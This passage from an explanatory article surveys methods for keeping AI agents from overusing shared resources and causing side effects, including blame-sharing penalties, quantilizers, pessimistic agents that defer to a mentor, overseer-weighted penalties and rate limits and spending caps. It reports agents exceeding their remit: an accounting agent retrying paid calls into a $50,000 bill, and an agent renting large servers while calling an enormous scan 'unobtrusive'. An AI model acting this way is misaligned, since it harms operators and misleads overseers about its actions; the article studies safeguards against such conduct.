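Each robot's penalty is the present harm multiplied by its score, bᵢ, and divided by the sum of all the robots' scores, so the penalties always add up to the harm. Each robot then plans again, taking its own penalty into account.

This fixes the calculation for many agents. If 20 agents hold five connections each, each gets a penalty of 3, and together the penalties equal the shortfall of 60. If they each request 10, the pool would be full even if any one of them were absent, but every agent still gets a penalty of 3 because every score includes the worst possible harm.

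The same term makes the penalties differ much less than usage does. If one agent holds 43 connections and 19 others hold three each, the large user gets a penalty of about 4.8 and each small user about 2.9. The large user has 14 times as many connections but receives only 1.6 times the penalty. Even an agent with no connections would receive a penalty. As Rustagi and Saisubramanian intended, the formula gives smaller penalties to robots already doing their best, but an operator who had to pay these penalties in money would have good reason to complain.

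Such even penalties matter less for the robots, because they use the penalty only to choose among plans that are about equally good for their tasks. That restriction is a bigger problem for the pool, where more connections always mean an earlier finish. With five connections, an agent finishes in 20 minutes and gets 0.82 of a full reward of 1. With two connections, which would leave the website unharmed, it takes 50 minutes and gets 0.61. The designer would have to let each agent give up about a fifth of the full reward for the penalty to have any effect.

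The researchers tested their method in simulations with teams of up to 100 robots in a warehouse, in a kitchen, and on a seabed where robots carrying chemical samples can damage coral. The method consistently reduced side effects more than the alternatives, even when only half the robots changed their plans. Planning for 100 robots took about four minutes in the seabed simulation and three and a half hours in the kitchen one.

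Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran two real robots on a small indoor course where some side effects were unavoidable. Robots that ignored side effects spent 40% of their time in harmful states, compared with 10% for robots using the version of the method that generalises blame to new situations. Robots using an adapted version of the reward from *Be Considerate* spent 47% of their time in harmful states, more than those that ignored side effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian explain that with few robots the joint penalty was small, so each robot did less to avoid side effects. A test of two robots on one course is too small to rank the methods, but it shows how sensitive a considerate reward can be to its scale.

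All this depends on a monitor that observes every agent and has a model of the harm. A shop that runs all 20 agents could build one. The owner of a public website would find it much harder. The crawlers that overloaded SourceHut, for example, came from tens of thousands of addresses, and their operators had no reason to accept a share of the blame.

### What language-model agents do without a penalty

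These methods are necessary only if language-model agents don't share resources sensibly by themselves. Experiments from 2026 suggest that they often don't, though the reasons differ.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, four copies of the same model draw on an energy reserve that renews fastest when half full. Each agent has its own battery and can reduce its demand or contribute surplus energy. Each is instructed to keep its own electricity on throughout the run. It is told that heavy use can reduce future capacity for the whole group, but it isn't asked to protect the reserve. The agents can't communicate or see what the others take.

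The researchers ran 180 trials of 24 rounds with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. The four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. When the reserve could renew by up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round, all three models kept it at least half full. When it could renew by at most 9.17, their requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times that amount. The reserve fell below half full by the fifth to seventh round, and its average shortfall over the run was between 39% and 58% of the half-full level.

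The agents could have avoided this without caring about each other. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they discounted each later round by 5%, but would run it down about as far as the language models did if they discounted by 10%. The agents' mistake resembled impatience, since they were the ones who lost service later. A penalty that protects an agent's own future options, such as relative reachability, might therefore help more here than it does with the website, whose losses never affect the agent.

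Larger groups bring a different problem. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with many assistants sharing one rate-limited service. Each assistant can use the service heavily for its own user or hold back to keep it available, and none can negotiate with the others.

Because querying a language model at every step would be expensive with hundreds of agents, Willis and colleagues asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a short program. Half the prompts used words such as "altruistic" to ask for a strategy that served the group, and the other half asked for a selfish one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini produced 9,216 strategies for three games. In the game closest to a shared resource, players harvest a stock that regrows, but it never grows back if everyone harvests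 intensively in the first round.

They then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and whether to give it group-minded or selfish instructions, and who tended to copy the choices of more successful users. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the results depended heavily on how many agents played in each group. In the percentages below, 0% is the worst total the players could have achieved and 100% is the best.

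| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 | Users with group-minded instructions, groups of 4 | Same, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared stock that regrows | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| Contributions to a common fund | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Joint effort to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

Four group-minded agents sometimes end up together in a small group by chance and do very well, which gives others a reason to copy them. This almost never happens in a group of 64. Even when every agent in a group of 64 used one of Gemini's group-minded strategies for the shared stock, the group reached only about half the possible welfare. The other two models' strategies did well at every group size.

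These simulations show where copying could lead, not what any company's agents will do. The players have only two choices, their strategies can't change during a game, and real users may stay with a product for reasons other than its results. Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments probably need reputations, communication or limits on what agents can do. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue more generally that well-aligned agents don't automatically form a cooperative group. Their paper sets out a position and a research agenda, and they say they don't yet have all the answers.

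*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found that more capable agents can reduce or worsen overuse of a shared resource, depending on how scarce it is. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. Each ran a very small language model, such as GPT-2, to predict the next round's demand from recent demand. Johnson compared five kinds of population, adding different models, learning from experience and the ability to form groups. The more elaborate populations overloaded the resource less when it had room for more than about half the agents, and more when it had room for fewer.

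When the resource had room for only one agent, the most elaborate population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. An agent wins in this game by using the resource when it is not overloaded or by staying away when it is. Johnson reports that some members of this population still "won" 84.2% of the time and describes this as individuals profiting from collective failure. But only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so most of those wins must have come from correctly expecting a crowd and staying away, which gave the winners nothing from the resource itself.

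The comparison is also less about intelligence than the title suggests. Agents in the simplest population made no predictions. Each tried the resource at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. When seven agents share a resource with room for one, this overloads it only about 26% of the time. But the designers had to give the agents both numbers, so their success is as much evidence for the value of knowing the right share as for the value of simplicity.

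Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with commercial models and told them the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and room for two, the larger models, among them GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and random choice would give 31.25%. They suggest that similar models reason alike from the same history and so tend to make the same choice. The 20 agents make the same mistake when they all see 40 spare connections.

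The size comparison is weak because the 43 runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the researchers added. Personality alone made a large difference. Three large-model agents sharing one place produced overload in 25% of rounds with a cautious personality and in 89% with an optimistic one. Caution also led to long waits. For agents that rarely asked for the resource, the longest stretch without it averaged 73.5 rounds. All these models are also well behind the best available in late 2026.

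The 20 agents at the shop could avoid most overloads if each chose at random, minute by minute, whether to work, but only if their average use stayed well below the website's capacity. Each agent needs five connections for 20 minutes, and the website can spare enough for eight agents at a time. If each agent works in any given minute with a probability of 0.4, eight are active on average, but more than eight are active in about 40% of minutes. Lowering the probability to 0.2 reduces this to about 1% of minutes but doubles the average time to finish from 50 minutes to 100. Taking turns would avoid both the overload and the extra delay, but the agents would have to agree on an order.

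## Conservatism: acting cautiously when the goal is uncertain

The proposals so far all depend on measuring harm, either as states the agent can no longer reach or as rewards that other users lose. A conservative agent instead avoids actions that are unusual or that it understands poorly, or it hands the decision to a person. At the shop, it might copy how a careful colleague uses the database, without anyone having to work out in advance why the colleague leaves 60 connections free.

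### Copying a trusted person's better choices

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent of this kind, called a quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as how often people take each action in the same situation. It ranks those actions by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the best fraction, q. When q is 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches 0, it always picks the best action that a trusted person might ever take.

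Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property that makes this safer than always taking the best action. If a trusted person takes action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

The quantilizer discards every action outside the top fraction q and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which multiplies each by at most 1/q. If costs are never negative, its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted person's. This bound holds for any such cost, including one the designer never thought of.

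Suppose a trusted operator spends $10,000 by mistake once in 10,000 choices, an expected cost of $1 per choice. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most $100 per choice. It reaches that limit if the mistake ranks among the best 1% of actions, perhaps because renting too many machines finishes the job sooner. The quantilizer then makes the mistake once in 100 choices. If the mistake ranks lower, the quantilizer never makes it.

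Suppose a careful colleague preparing the sales report at noon takes 10 connections from the shop's pool 50% of the time, 20 connections 30% of the time, and 40 connections 19% of the time. The remaining 1% of the time, the colleague takes all 100 by mistake. An agent that ranks these choices by speed would behave as follows.

| q | Chance of taking all 100 | Expected shortfall for the website, in connection-minutes | Average time to finish |
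|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.6 | 7 minutes |
| 0.2 | 5% | 3 | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.1 | 10% | 6 | 2.35 minutes |
| 0.01 | 100% | 60 | 1 minute |

A q of 0.2 works fairly well. The agent finishes almost three times as fast as the colleague and usually takes 40 connections. Lowering q to 0.1 doubles the expected harm and saves about four seconds. At 0.01, the agent always repeats the colleague's mistake.

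This method can also adapt to the time of day. If the colleague takes all 100 connections at four in the morning and the designer keeps a separate distribution for each hour, the agent will take all 100 at that hour too. The considerate reward could adapt only because somebody had described what the website needs. This method relies on the colleague's habits instead, so the shop must have a record of them. Operators often give an agent a job because nobody has been doing it, and in that case there is no record to use.

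Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the agent's reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned its reward by leaning forward, and an agent that maximised this reward fell over. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the better-scoring games in a set of human demonstrations. They beat the reward-maximising agents on the designer's true measure in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better in the hopping game with q at 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee for only one of the three games, a pinball game in which the quantilizers did worse than imitation. The results therefore support staying close to human behaviour more strongly than they support picking the top fraction of that behaviour.

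A similar method is already easy to use with language models. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a second model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if it is among the N, so its chance of winning is at most N times its chance of being sampled in a single draw. A quantilizer with q equal to 1/N has the same bound. But here the trusted distribution is the language model itself, which may be less careful than a colleague. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds pessimism by lowering the scores of answers whose scores are uncertain, and tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. An agent that chose its commands this way might avoid bizarre ones but still keep retrying a failed call, because a retry is an ordinary command. Training a model to be a quantilizer is harder, and is an open problem according to a reply in the comments on Forethought's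 newsletter.

### Thousands of ordinary steps

When an agent makes many choices, the factor of 1/q can apply to each one, so a sequence of n choices can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as it was for the trusted person. The introductory post *Explained Simply* says that a quantilizer has only a minuscule chance of doing something extreme, which can be true of a single choice but may not hold for a long sequence.

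The accounting agent that kept retrying a correction shows how this goes wrong. Suppose that after each failure, a careful engineer tries again half the time and otherwise inspects the record. The engineer will retry 20 times in a row in about one case in a million. Now suppose a quantilizer with q at 0.5 faces the same choice and ranks retrying above inspecting, because a successful retry would finish the task at once. It will retry every time. It only doubles the probability of a normal action at each step, but over 20 steps this makes a one-in-a-million run certain. Over 15,000 retries, the probability of the run grows by a factor with 4,516 digits, so the bound is useless.

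If one purchase has no effect on the next, the total expected cost of many purchases is still at most 1/q times the trusted person's total. A retry loop is different because each call happens only if the agent decided to continue after the previous one. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

One solution is to choose once among complete ways of doing the task, as Carey does for games with many moves. If engineers retry 20 times in one run out of a million, a quantilizer that picks from the better half of whole runs will retry 20 times in at most two runs out of a million. But the designer then needs a trusted distribution over whole runs. An agent can't replay a recorded run on a database that responds differently, so it would have to learn a complete strategy from the records.

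The factor can also multiply across agents. Suppose each of the 20 people sharing the pool takes one connection 90% of the time and five connections 10% of the time. Together they exceed the 40 spare connections about 1% of the time. If 20 quantilizers with q = 0.1 replace them, each one always takes five, and the website always gets none. The chance of a shortage rises about ninetyfold, although no quantilizer is more than ten times as likely to make any given choice as the person it replaced.

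### Expecting the worst and asking a mentor

A quantilizer doesn't consider why an action might be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that plans for the worst plausible explanation of how its world works. The agent weights each explanation, or world-model, by how well that model has predicted events so far. It then takes the highest-weighted models until their total weight exceeds a fixed fraction, β, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

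Suppose the shop's agent gives a weight of 0.90 to a model in which only the report affects its reward. It gives 0.08 to a model in which a stalled website would end its reward forever, and the remaining 0.02 to other possibilities. With β at 0.8, it considers only the first model and takes all 100 connections. With β at 0.95, it must also consider the second, in which taking all 100 is worth nothing, so it takes 40.

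The agent can also defer to a mentor, who may be a person or an existing program known to be safe. At each step, it picks one world-model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their weights, and calculates X, the value of letting the mentor act. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own best plan. Both lie between 0 and 1. It asks the mentor if

X > Y + Z

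where Z is a random positive number, for example one drawn evenly from 0 to 2. It also asks whenever Y is 0, because every plan then looks potentially disastrous.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking falls towards zero. Their main safety result is that if β is high enough, the agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, though the mentor still might. The proof alters the true model of the world so that all reward stops once the event occurs. Until the event happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can rule out the altered one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore continues to take the altered model into account and avoids the event.

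This would help the shop because the designer doesn't have to describe the event. If the website has never run short of connections, the agent probably won't be the first to cause a shortage. The result would also suit a monthly budget, since spending more than anyone ever has in a month would be unprecedented. But if the website runs short even once, whoever caused it, and the agent keeps collecting reward for its reports, it learns that shortages don't reduce its reward. The guarantee then no longer covers shortages, even though a second one hurts customers as much as the first.

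The agent may also take some of the mentor's rare actions far more often than the mentor does. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns twice the reward. Over time the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. The agent probably never does anything the mentor would never do, but it has no limit like the quantilizer's 1/q on how much more often it can take an action. If the mentor occasionally takes all 100 connections at noon, the agent could therefore end up doing so on most days.

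Whether an agent in a retry loop asks the mentor depends on what it expects from its next attempt. Suppose it values its own plan at 0.5 and the mentor's at 0.9. With Z between 0 and 2, it asks with probability 0.2 at each step, so it has about a 99% chance of asking within 20 calls. Repetition defeats the quantilizer but helps here, because each failed call gives the agent another chance to ask. However, if the agent is as confident in its next correction as in the mentor's, it will never ask. Cohen and Hutter's agent would lose that confidence as failures accumulated. A language model might not, since it can treat each slightly different correction as a new idea.

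Pessimism could also stop the loop without the agent asking a question. A hundredth consecutive failure on one record is probably unprecedented, so a high enough β would make the agent avoid it. But the same β would also make the agent avoid many harmless things that had never happened before, such as the first report of more than 100 pages. The mentor would have to go first each time, so the agent would be of little use to a shop that wanted to reduce its staff's workload.

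Asking a mentor helps only if the mentor gives a good answer. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may fail to recognise a plan that leads to disaster, even one the mentor would never have carried out. The DN42 agent rented its servers after its operator had agreed to the project. The proofs also assume an agent with unlimited computing power. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful version, although they hope that approximations would keep some of its caution.

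### A penalty weight that responds to losses

Calibrated Collective Oversight, the method of Overman and Bayati, can work with today's language models because it doesn't change the model. The main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score, U. Other scorers, called overseers, rate the same actions. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a formula or anything else that produces a number. One action is the baseline, a cautious default that the method assumes to be safe. The penalty for an action is

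Δ(s, a) = sum over all overseers i of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, baseline)|

and the system carries out the action with the highest value of U − λΔ. This is the penalty from attainable utility preservation with scores in place of Q-values.

Instead of fixing λ, the operator chooses a target, α, for the average loss. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the penalty weight:

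λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

The step size η controls how quickly λ changes. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.05, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one loss.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to step t is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. The second term shrinks as the system gains experience. If λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, it is 0.11 after 100 actions and 0.011 after 1,000. The bound holds even if an opponent chooses the situations, as long as the baseline really causes no loss.

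They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each assigned one issue, such as honesty or fairness. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. Each result below is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

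| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed close to their targets. In the first game, the agent could avoid many violations without losing reward, but in the second it lost about a fifth of its reward even with the loosest target. Sonnet 4.5 also judged every available action for violations before the agent chose, so the system always had a good baseline. A shop usually can't find out which action will cause an outage before taking it, so the test was easier than most real work in this respect.

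A separate experiment compared this method, which adjusts λ, with attainable utility preservation at a fixed λ. An agent crossed a grid where wildlife was plentiful in summer and sparse in winter, much as a database has busy and quiet hours. In the summer example, the adjustable agent did less harm than the fixed agent, 61 units against 88, and waited less. In the winter example, it visited 36 cells to the fixed agent's 19 but did more harm, 55 units against 19. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off because each winter step puts fewer animals at risk. Across both examples, the adjustable agent did slightly more total harm, 116 units against 107, so its advantage was getting more done.

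### Finding a loss signal

For the shop, the simplest loss is 1 if the website runs short of connections and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the agent can take 10, 40 or 100 connections, with 10 as the baseline. A single overseer reports the share of the pool the agent would hold. With the rewards from the basic example, the agent takes 100 connections when λ is below about 0.025, 40 when λ is between 0.025 and 0.236, and 10 when λ is higher.

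If λ starts at 0, the first noon report takes all 100 connections and causes an outage. This raises λ to 0.095, so the agent switches to 40. Each harmless report then lowers λ a little, and after 15 of them the agent takes 100 again. From then on it causes one outage in every 20 reports, which is the 5% the operator allowed. The agent could have kept taking 40 connections, which worked well and harmed nobody, but the rule keeps lowering λ until there is another outage.

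Setting α to 0 would stop this cycle. After the first outage, λ would rise to 0.1 and stay there, and the agent would keep taking 40 connections. But λ could never fall, so two more outages, even if a power cut caused them, would raise it to 0.3 and permanently restrict the agent to 10 connections.

Quiet periods cause another difficulty. Under the update rule as written, 1,000 harmless reports at night would lower λ by 5. This would take λ well below zero, where the agent earns a bonus for worrying its overseers, and bringing it back to zero would then take 53 outages in a row. An operator can prevent this by keeping λ at or above zero, and could keep a separate λ for busy hours.

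When a service has a rate limit, an agent can use refusals of its own requests as a loss signal, but this signal may miss the harm to other users. The service refuses requests above the limit immediately, and an agent that sends no requests is never refused, so doing nothing is a safe baseline. But if the agent sends its requests first, it may use up the whole allowance without getting a refusal, while every later user gets one. The loss should therefore count refusals of other users' requests, which only the service or a shared gateway can observe.

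The proof fails when many agents share a service and each counts other users' refusals as part of its loss. If 19 careless agents keep the service full, the twentieth records a loss even when it does nothing. Its λ keeps rising until it stops working, which doesn't help the other users. Doing nothing would be safe again if all 20 used the method and could reduce their requests together, but someone would have to control the whole group or at least persuade every operator to adopt the method.

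The retry loop is hard for the overseers to detect. Overman and Bayati show that the required λ is at most the largest utility gain over the baseline divided by the smallest penalty on a harmful action. Suppose retrying yields 0.1 more utility than stopping, and each retry looks so normal that its penalty is only 0.001. The agent will keep retrying until λ reaches 100, which takes at least 1,000 losses if η is 0.1. An overseer that counted previous attempts could give the thousandth retry a much larger penalty than the first.

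Bills arrive too late to provide the loss. If the system learns of each loss at most D steps after the action, the bound becomes

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + D + 1)/(t + 1)

Overman and Bayati correctly describe the extra term as temporary, but D counts actions rather than hours. At four calls a second, a bill that lags by a day arrives about 346,000 calls late. The accounting agent made all its 15,000 or so calls in under an hour, so the loop would have ended before λ changed at all. The agent would have to make about seven million calls, costing roughly $23 million, to bring the extra term down to 0.05.

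A useful signal would have to estimate the cost of each call as it happens, for example by recording a loss whenever spending exceeds a planned rate. Even then, the method controls an average, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. A single ruinous purchase counts as a loss of at most 1, and λ rises only after the agent has spent the money.

### Caution as a written instruction

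The simplest way to make a language model cautious is to instruct it to be cautious, which developers do both in task instructions and in general documents that describe how their models should behave. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI also lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the damage from mistakes.

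OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. These aims can conflict over details such as how many connections to use for a sales report. An agent that asked about every such detail would be tiresome, but one that recognised only deletions and payments as side effects would take all 100 connections without asking.

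*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a comparable document that sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Such a text can cover situations that no designer anticipated, which was also the aim of the mathematical proposals. But it describes what a developer wants, and only tests or experience can show how an agent behaves when a queue builds up. An agent can describe its actions as cautious when they are not, as the DN42 agent did when it called its enormous scan "unobtrusive".

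More specific instructions should work better if the agent can follow them. A literal agent told to "use as few connections as possible" would take one and spend 100 minutes on the report. "Leave 60 connections free for the website" describes what the shop wants at noon, but to follow it, the agent has to check how many connections are in use before it opens more. Even that check would not protect the website if all 20 agents made it at once.

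Keeping to a budget requires similar bookkeeping. An accounting agent with $50 to spend, at about $3.30 a call, should stop after 15 calls. It has to know the price, which the provider may reveal only on the bill, and keep an accurate count even if the software around it shortens the record of its earlier work. Showing the agent a running total before each call would remove most of this difficulty, though it would still have to stop at $50 even if the task was unfinished.

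Experiments with shared resources suggest that wording affects behaviour but can't be relied on. In Mori and Johnson's game, agents with a cautious personality overloaded the resource far less often than optimistic ones. But a warning about later supply did not stop the agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* from running down their reserve when energy was scarce. Neither experiment gave the agents a spending limit, though the energy agents had to choose between finishing the present task and saving something for later, much as an agent near the end of its budget does.

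## Quotas, rate limits and spending caps

Software outside an agent can count its requests, connections or spending and block any that would exceed a set limit, so an operator doesn't have to trust the agent to follow a written spending limit. Engineers used such limits long before language models existed, and they work whether or not the agent understands their purpose.

### Limiting the rate

A common way to limit requests is a token bucket. The tokens here are permissions to make a call, not the pieces of text that a language model processes. The bucket holds up to a fixed number of tokens and refills at a steady rate. Each call uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, further calls wait or fail.

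If the bucket holds 20 tokens and refills at 10 a second, an agent that wants to make 100 calls can make 20 at once and the other 80 over the next eight seconds. In any period of t seconds, it can make at most 20 + 10t calls. A cruder limit of 600 calls a minute, with a counter that resets on the minute, would let the agent make 600 calls just before the reset and 600 just after.

Anthropic uses a token bucket to limit how often programs can call its models, and may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, according to its *Rate limits*. A program that exceeds its limit receives a 429 error, the web's code for too many requests. *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* adds that the error comes with the required waiting time.

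A bucket limits how fast an agent makes calls, but not how many it makes in total. At 10 calls a second, an agent can make 864,000 calls a day. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill made just over four calls a second, so this bucket would not have slowed it down. Rate limits therefore suit renewable resources much better than depletable ones.

They don't reliably protect database connections either, because the number of connections in use depends on how long each query takes:

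average connections in use = queries per second × seconds per query

An agent that sends 10 queries a second uses one connection on average if each query takes a tenth of a second. If each query takes 10 seconds, it uses 100 connections, which is the shop's whole pool.

### Limiting how much is in use

Limiting connections directly is simpler for the shop. Many databases let an administrator set a maximum for each user account. If the agents share an account with a maximum of 40, the other 60 connections are effectively reserved for the website. One agent working alone then finishes its sales report in two and a half minutes. If 20 agents share the account and wait their turn, they all finish in 50 minutes, and no customer gets an error.

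The maximum has to apply to the agents as a group, because separate limits of 10 each would still let 20 agents fill the whole pool.

A shared maximum also limits the damage from leaks. If leaked connections still count toward the agents' maximum, a leak of 20 leaves the agents with 20, and a second leaves them with none. A third leak, which would have left the website short, can't happen, so the website keeps its 60 connections.

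Agyemang and colleagues built this kind of limit into HiveMind, a program that sits between a group of agents and the company that provides their language model. HiveMind limits how many requests can be in progress at once and makes the rest wait.

### Backing off

When a service refuses a request, the program that sent it has to decide when to try again. Trying again immediately adds to the load. The usual solution is to wait longer after each failure and add a random amount to each wait, so that programs that failed together don't all return together. HiveMind's delay before retry k is

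min(d_max, d_base × 2ᵏ + a random amount between 0 and d_base)

If d_base is one second and k starts at 0, the waits are 1 to 2 seconds, then 2 to 3, 4 to 5 and 8 to 9, up to the maximum. If the service's response includes a wait time, HiveMind uses that instead.

The random part of the wait never exceeds one second here, so ten agents that fail at the same moment will all retry within a second of each other, however long they have waited. Engineers call this a thundering herd. HiveMind avoids it by sending every retry through the same queue as new requests.

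If the accounting agent had used these delays, with a maximum of 60 seconds, it could have made only about 65 attempts in an hour, at a cost of roughly $215. But the delays start only when the software detects an error, and the agent's paid calls may well have succeeded while the correction they were meant to produce failed. HiveMind retries calls after network failures and refusals by the provider, but it cannot detect that an agent has successfully requested the same useless correction 100 times.

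A circuit breaker stops all requests to a service that seems to be failing. By default, HiveMind's breaker opens when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed. It rejects all requests for 10 seconds, then lets one test request through. If that request succeeds, normal traffic resumes. If not, the breaker opens again. This gives an overloaded database time to recover, but the breaker opens only after the failures have already affected someone.

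Internet senders use a gentler rule to share a connection without communicating with each other. Each sender gradually speeds up until it detects signs of congestion, such as lost data, and then cuts its speed sharply, often by half. Suppose two senders share a connection that can carry 40 units, and one is sending 30 while the other sends 10. Both halve their speeds, to 15 and 5, and then each adds 10, which fills the connection again at 25 and 15. After the next round they are at 22.5 and 17.5. Halving shrinks the gap between them and equal increases don't change it, so the shares gradually even out.

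This is close to what the 20 agents at the shop need, since each can follow the rule without knowing how many others there are. It works only if they all follow it, because an agent that never slows down takes whatever the others give up. The senders also keep speeding up until they cause congestion again, so the shop's agents would repeatedly slow the website a little to find the limit. HiveMind applies the rule to the group's total instead. It raises the number of simultaneous requests by 0.5 at a time while responses arrive promptly, and halves it when they slow down or fail.

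### One allowance for a whole organisation

Model providers usually set rate limits for a customer's whole organisation, so one team can use up the allowance another team needs. tianpan.co's *The Noisy Neighbor Is You* describes a typical case, in which a company's customer chatbot starts failing one afternoon, although nobody has changed it, because another team has started summarising a few hundred thousand old documents on the same account. The chatbot's engineers lose time checking their own work when the cause is in a program they don't run.

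In that account, increasing a batch job from 4 parallel workers to 40 can be enough to exhaust the shared limit. Suppose the organisation may use 300,000 tokens a minute, and each worker sends a 5,000-token request every five seconds. Four workers use 240,000 tokens a minute, which leaves 60,000 for the chatbot. Forty would use 2.4 million, so they reach the limit in their second round of requests, and the provider then refuses the chatbot's requests as well as theirs. Longer delays between retries would reduce the number of refusals but would not give customers' requests priority over the processing of old documents.

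The post is an illustration rather than a documented incident, but similar failures appear in public bug reports. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) collects examples from six frameworks for building agents. In one, a faulty loop made so many calls that every agent on the system hit the rate limit. In another, background tasks took all the available slots and a user's urgent message waited more than six hours.

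The obvious remedy is to divide the allowance. Anthropic's customers can split an account into workspaces and set a rate limit for each, and OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* describes similar limits for individual projects. But an Anthropic workspace without its own limit inherits the organisation's, so it can use the entire allowance. If the team with the old documents had been limited to 200,000 tokens a minute, the batch job would have left at least 100,000 for the chatbot.

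Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, also recommends separating agents by priority. Its *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* recommends running customer-facing agents on different infrastructure from background agents. Operators should track each agent's token use on shared language models and can buy fixed capacity for agents that can't wait. Alarms should combine several signs of trouble, such as growing queues and rapid token use, and automatically take tools away from low-priority agents when the combined measure gets too high.

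All of this involves AWS's own paid products, so the company has an interest in recommending it. But AWS is right on the main point that when long background tasks already hold every slot, putting urgent requests at the front of the queue doesn't help, while giving them separate capacity does.

### Alerts, caps and late bills

Spending needs a limit on the total. Many services offer only an alert, which sends an email and lets the spending continue. A hard cap blocks further use. OpenAI's *Spend limits* says the company offers both, and warns that a hard cap can interrupt a live service and that spending can slightly exceed the cap before it takes effect.

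An agent also has to distinguish a spending limit from a rate limit. OpenAI's hard spending limit returns the same 429 error number as a rate limit, with a different text code. Waiting a few seconds helps with a rate limit, but OpenAI notes that retrying doesn't help when the money has run out. A program that checks only the error number may keep retrying until the next month.

A cap also depends on knowing what the agent has spent. AWS updates its budget data up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and the charges can take up to 24 hours to reach its billing reports, as InfoQ explains. AWS customers could already set a budget to trigger an automatic restriction, but the trigger relies on the same late data. The possible overrun is roughly

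spending per hour × hours of delay

An eight-hour delay would cost $8 for a loop that costs a dollar an hour, but $400,000 at the accounting agent's $50,000 an hour. InfoQ reports that attackers stole the keys of a three-person agency and spent $14,000 on Claude models in one day. The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month.

AWS logs the rental of a machine within minutes, so an operator who sets an alert on large rentals can react hours before the charge appears. Blocking such rentals is better still. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive types of machine in any account that an agent uses. This would have stopped the DN42 agent from renting its five 48-processor servers, but the account also needs a limit on the number of machines, because an agent could still rent hundreds of small ones.

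### The new caps from Google and Amazon

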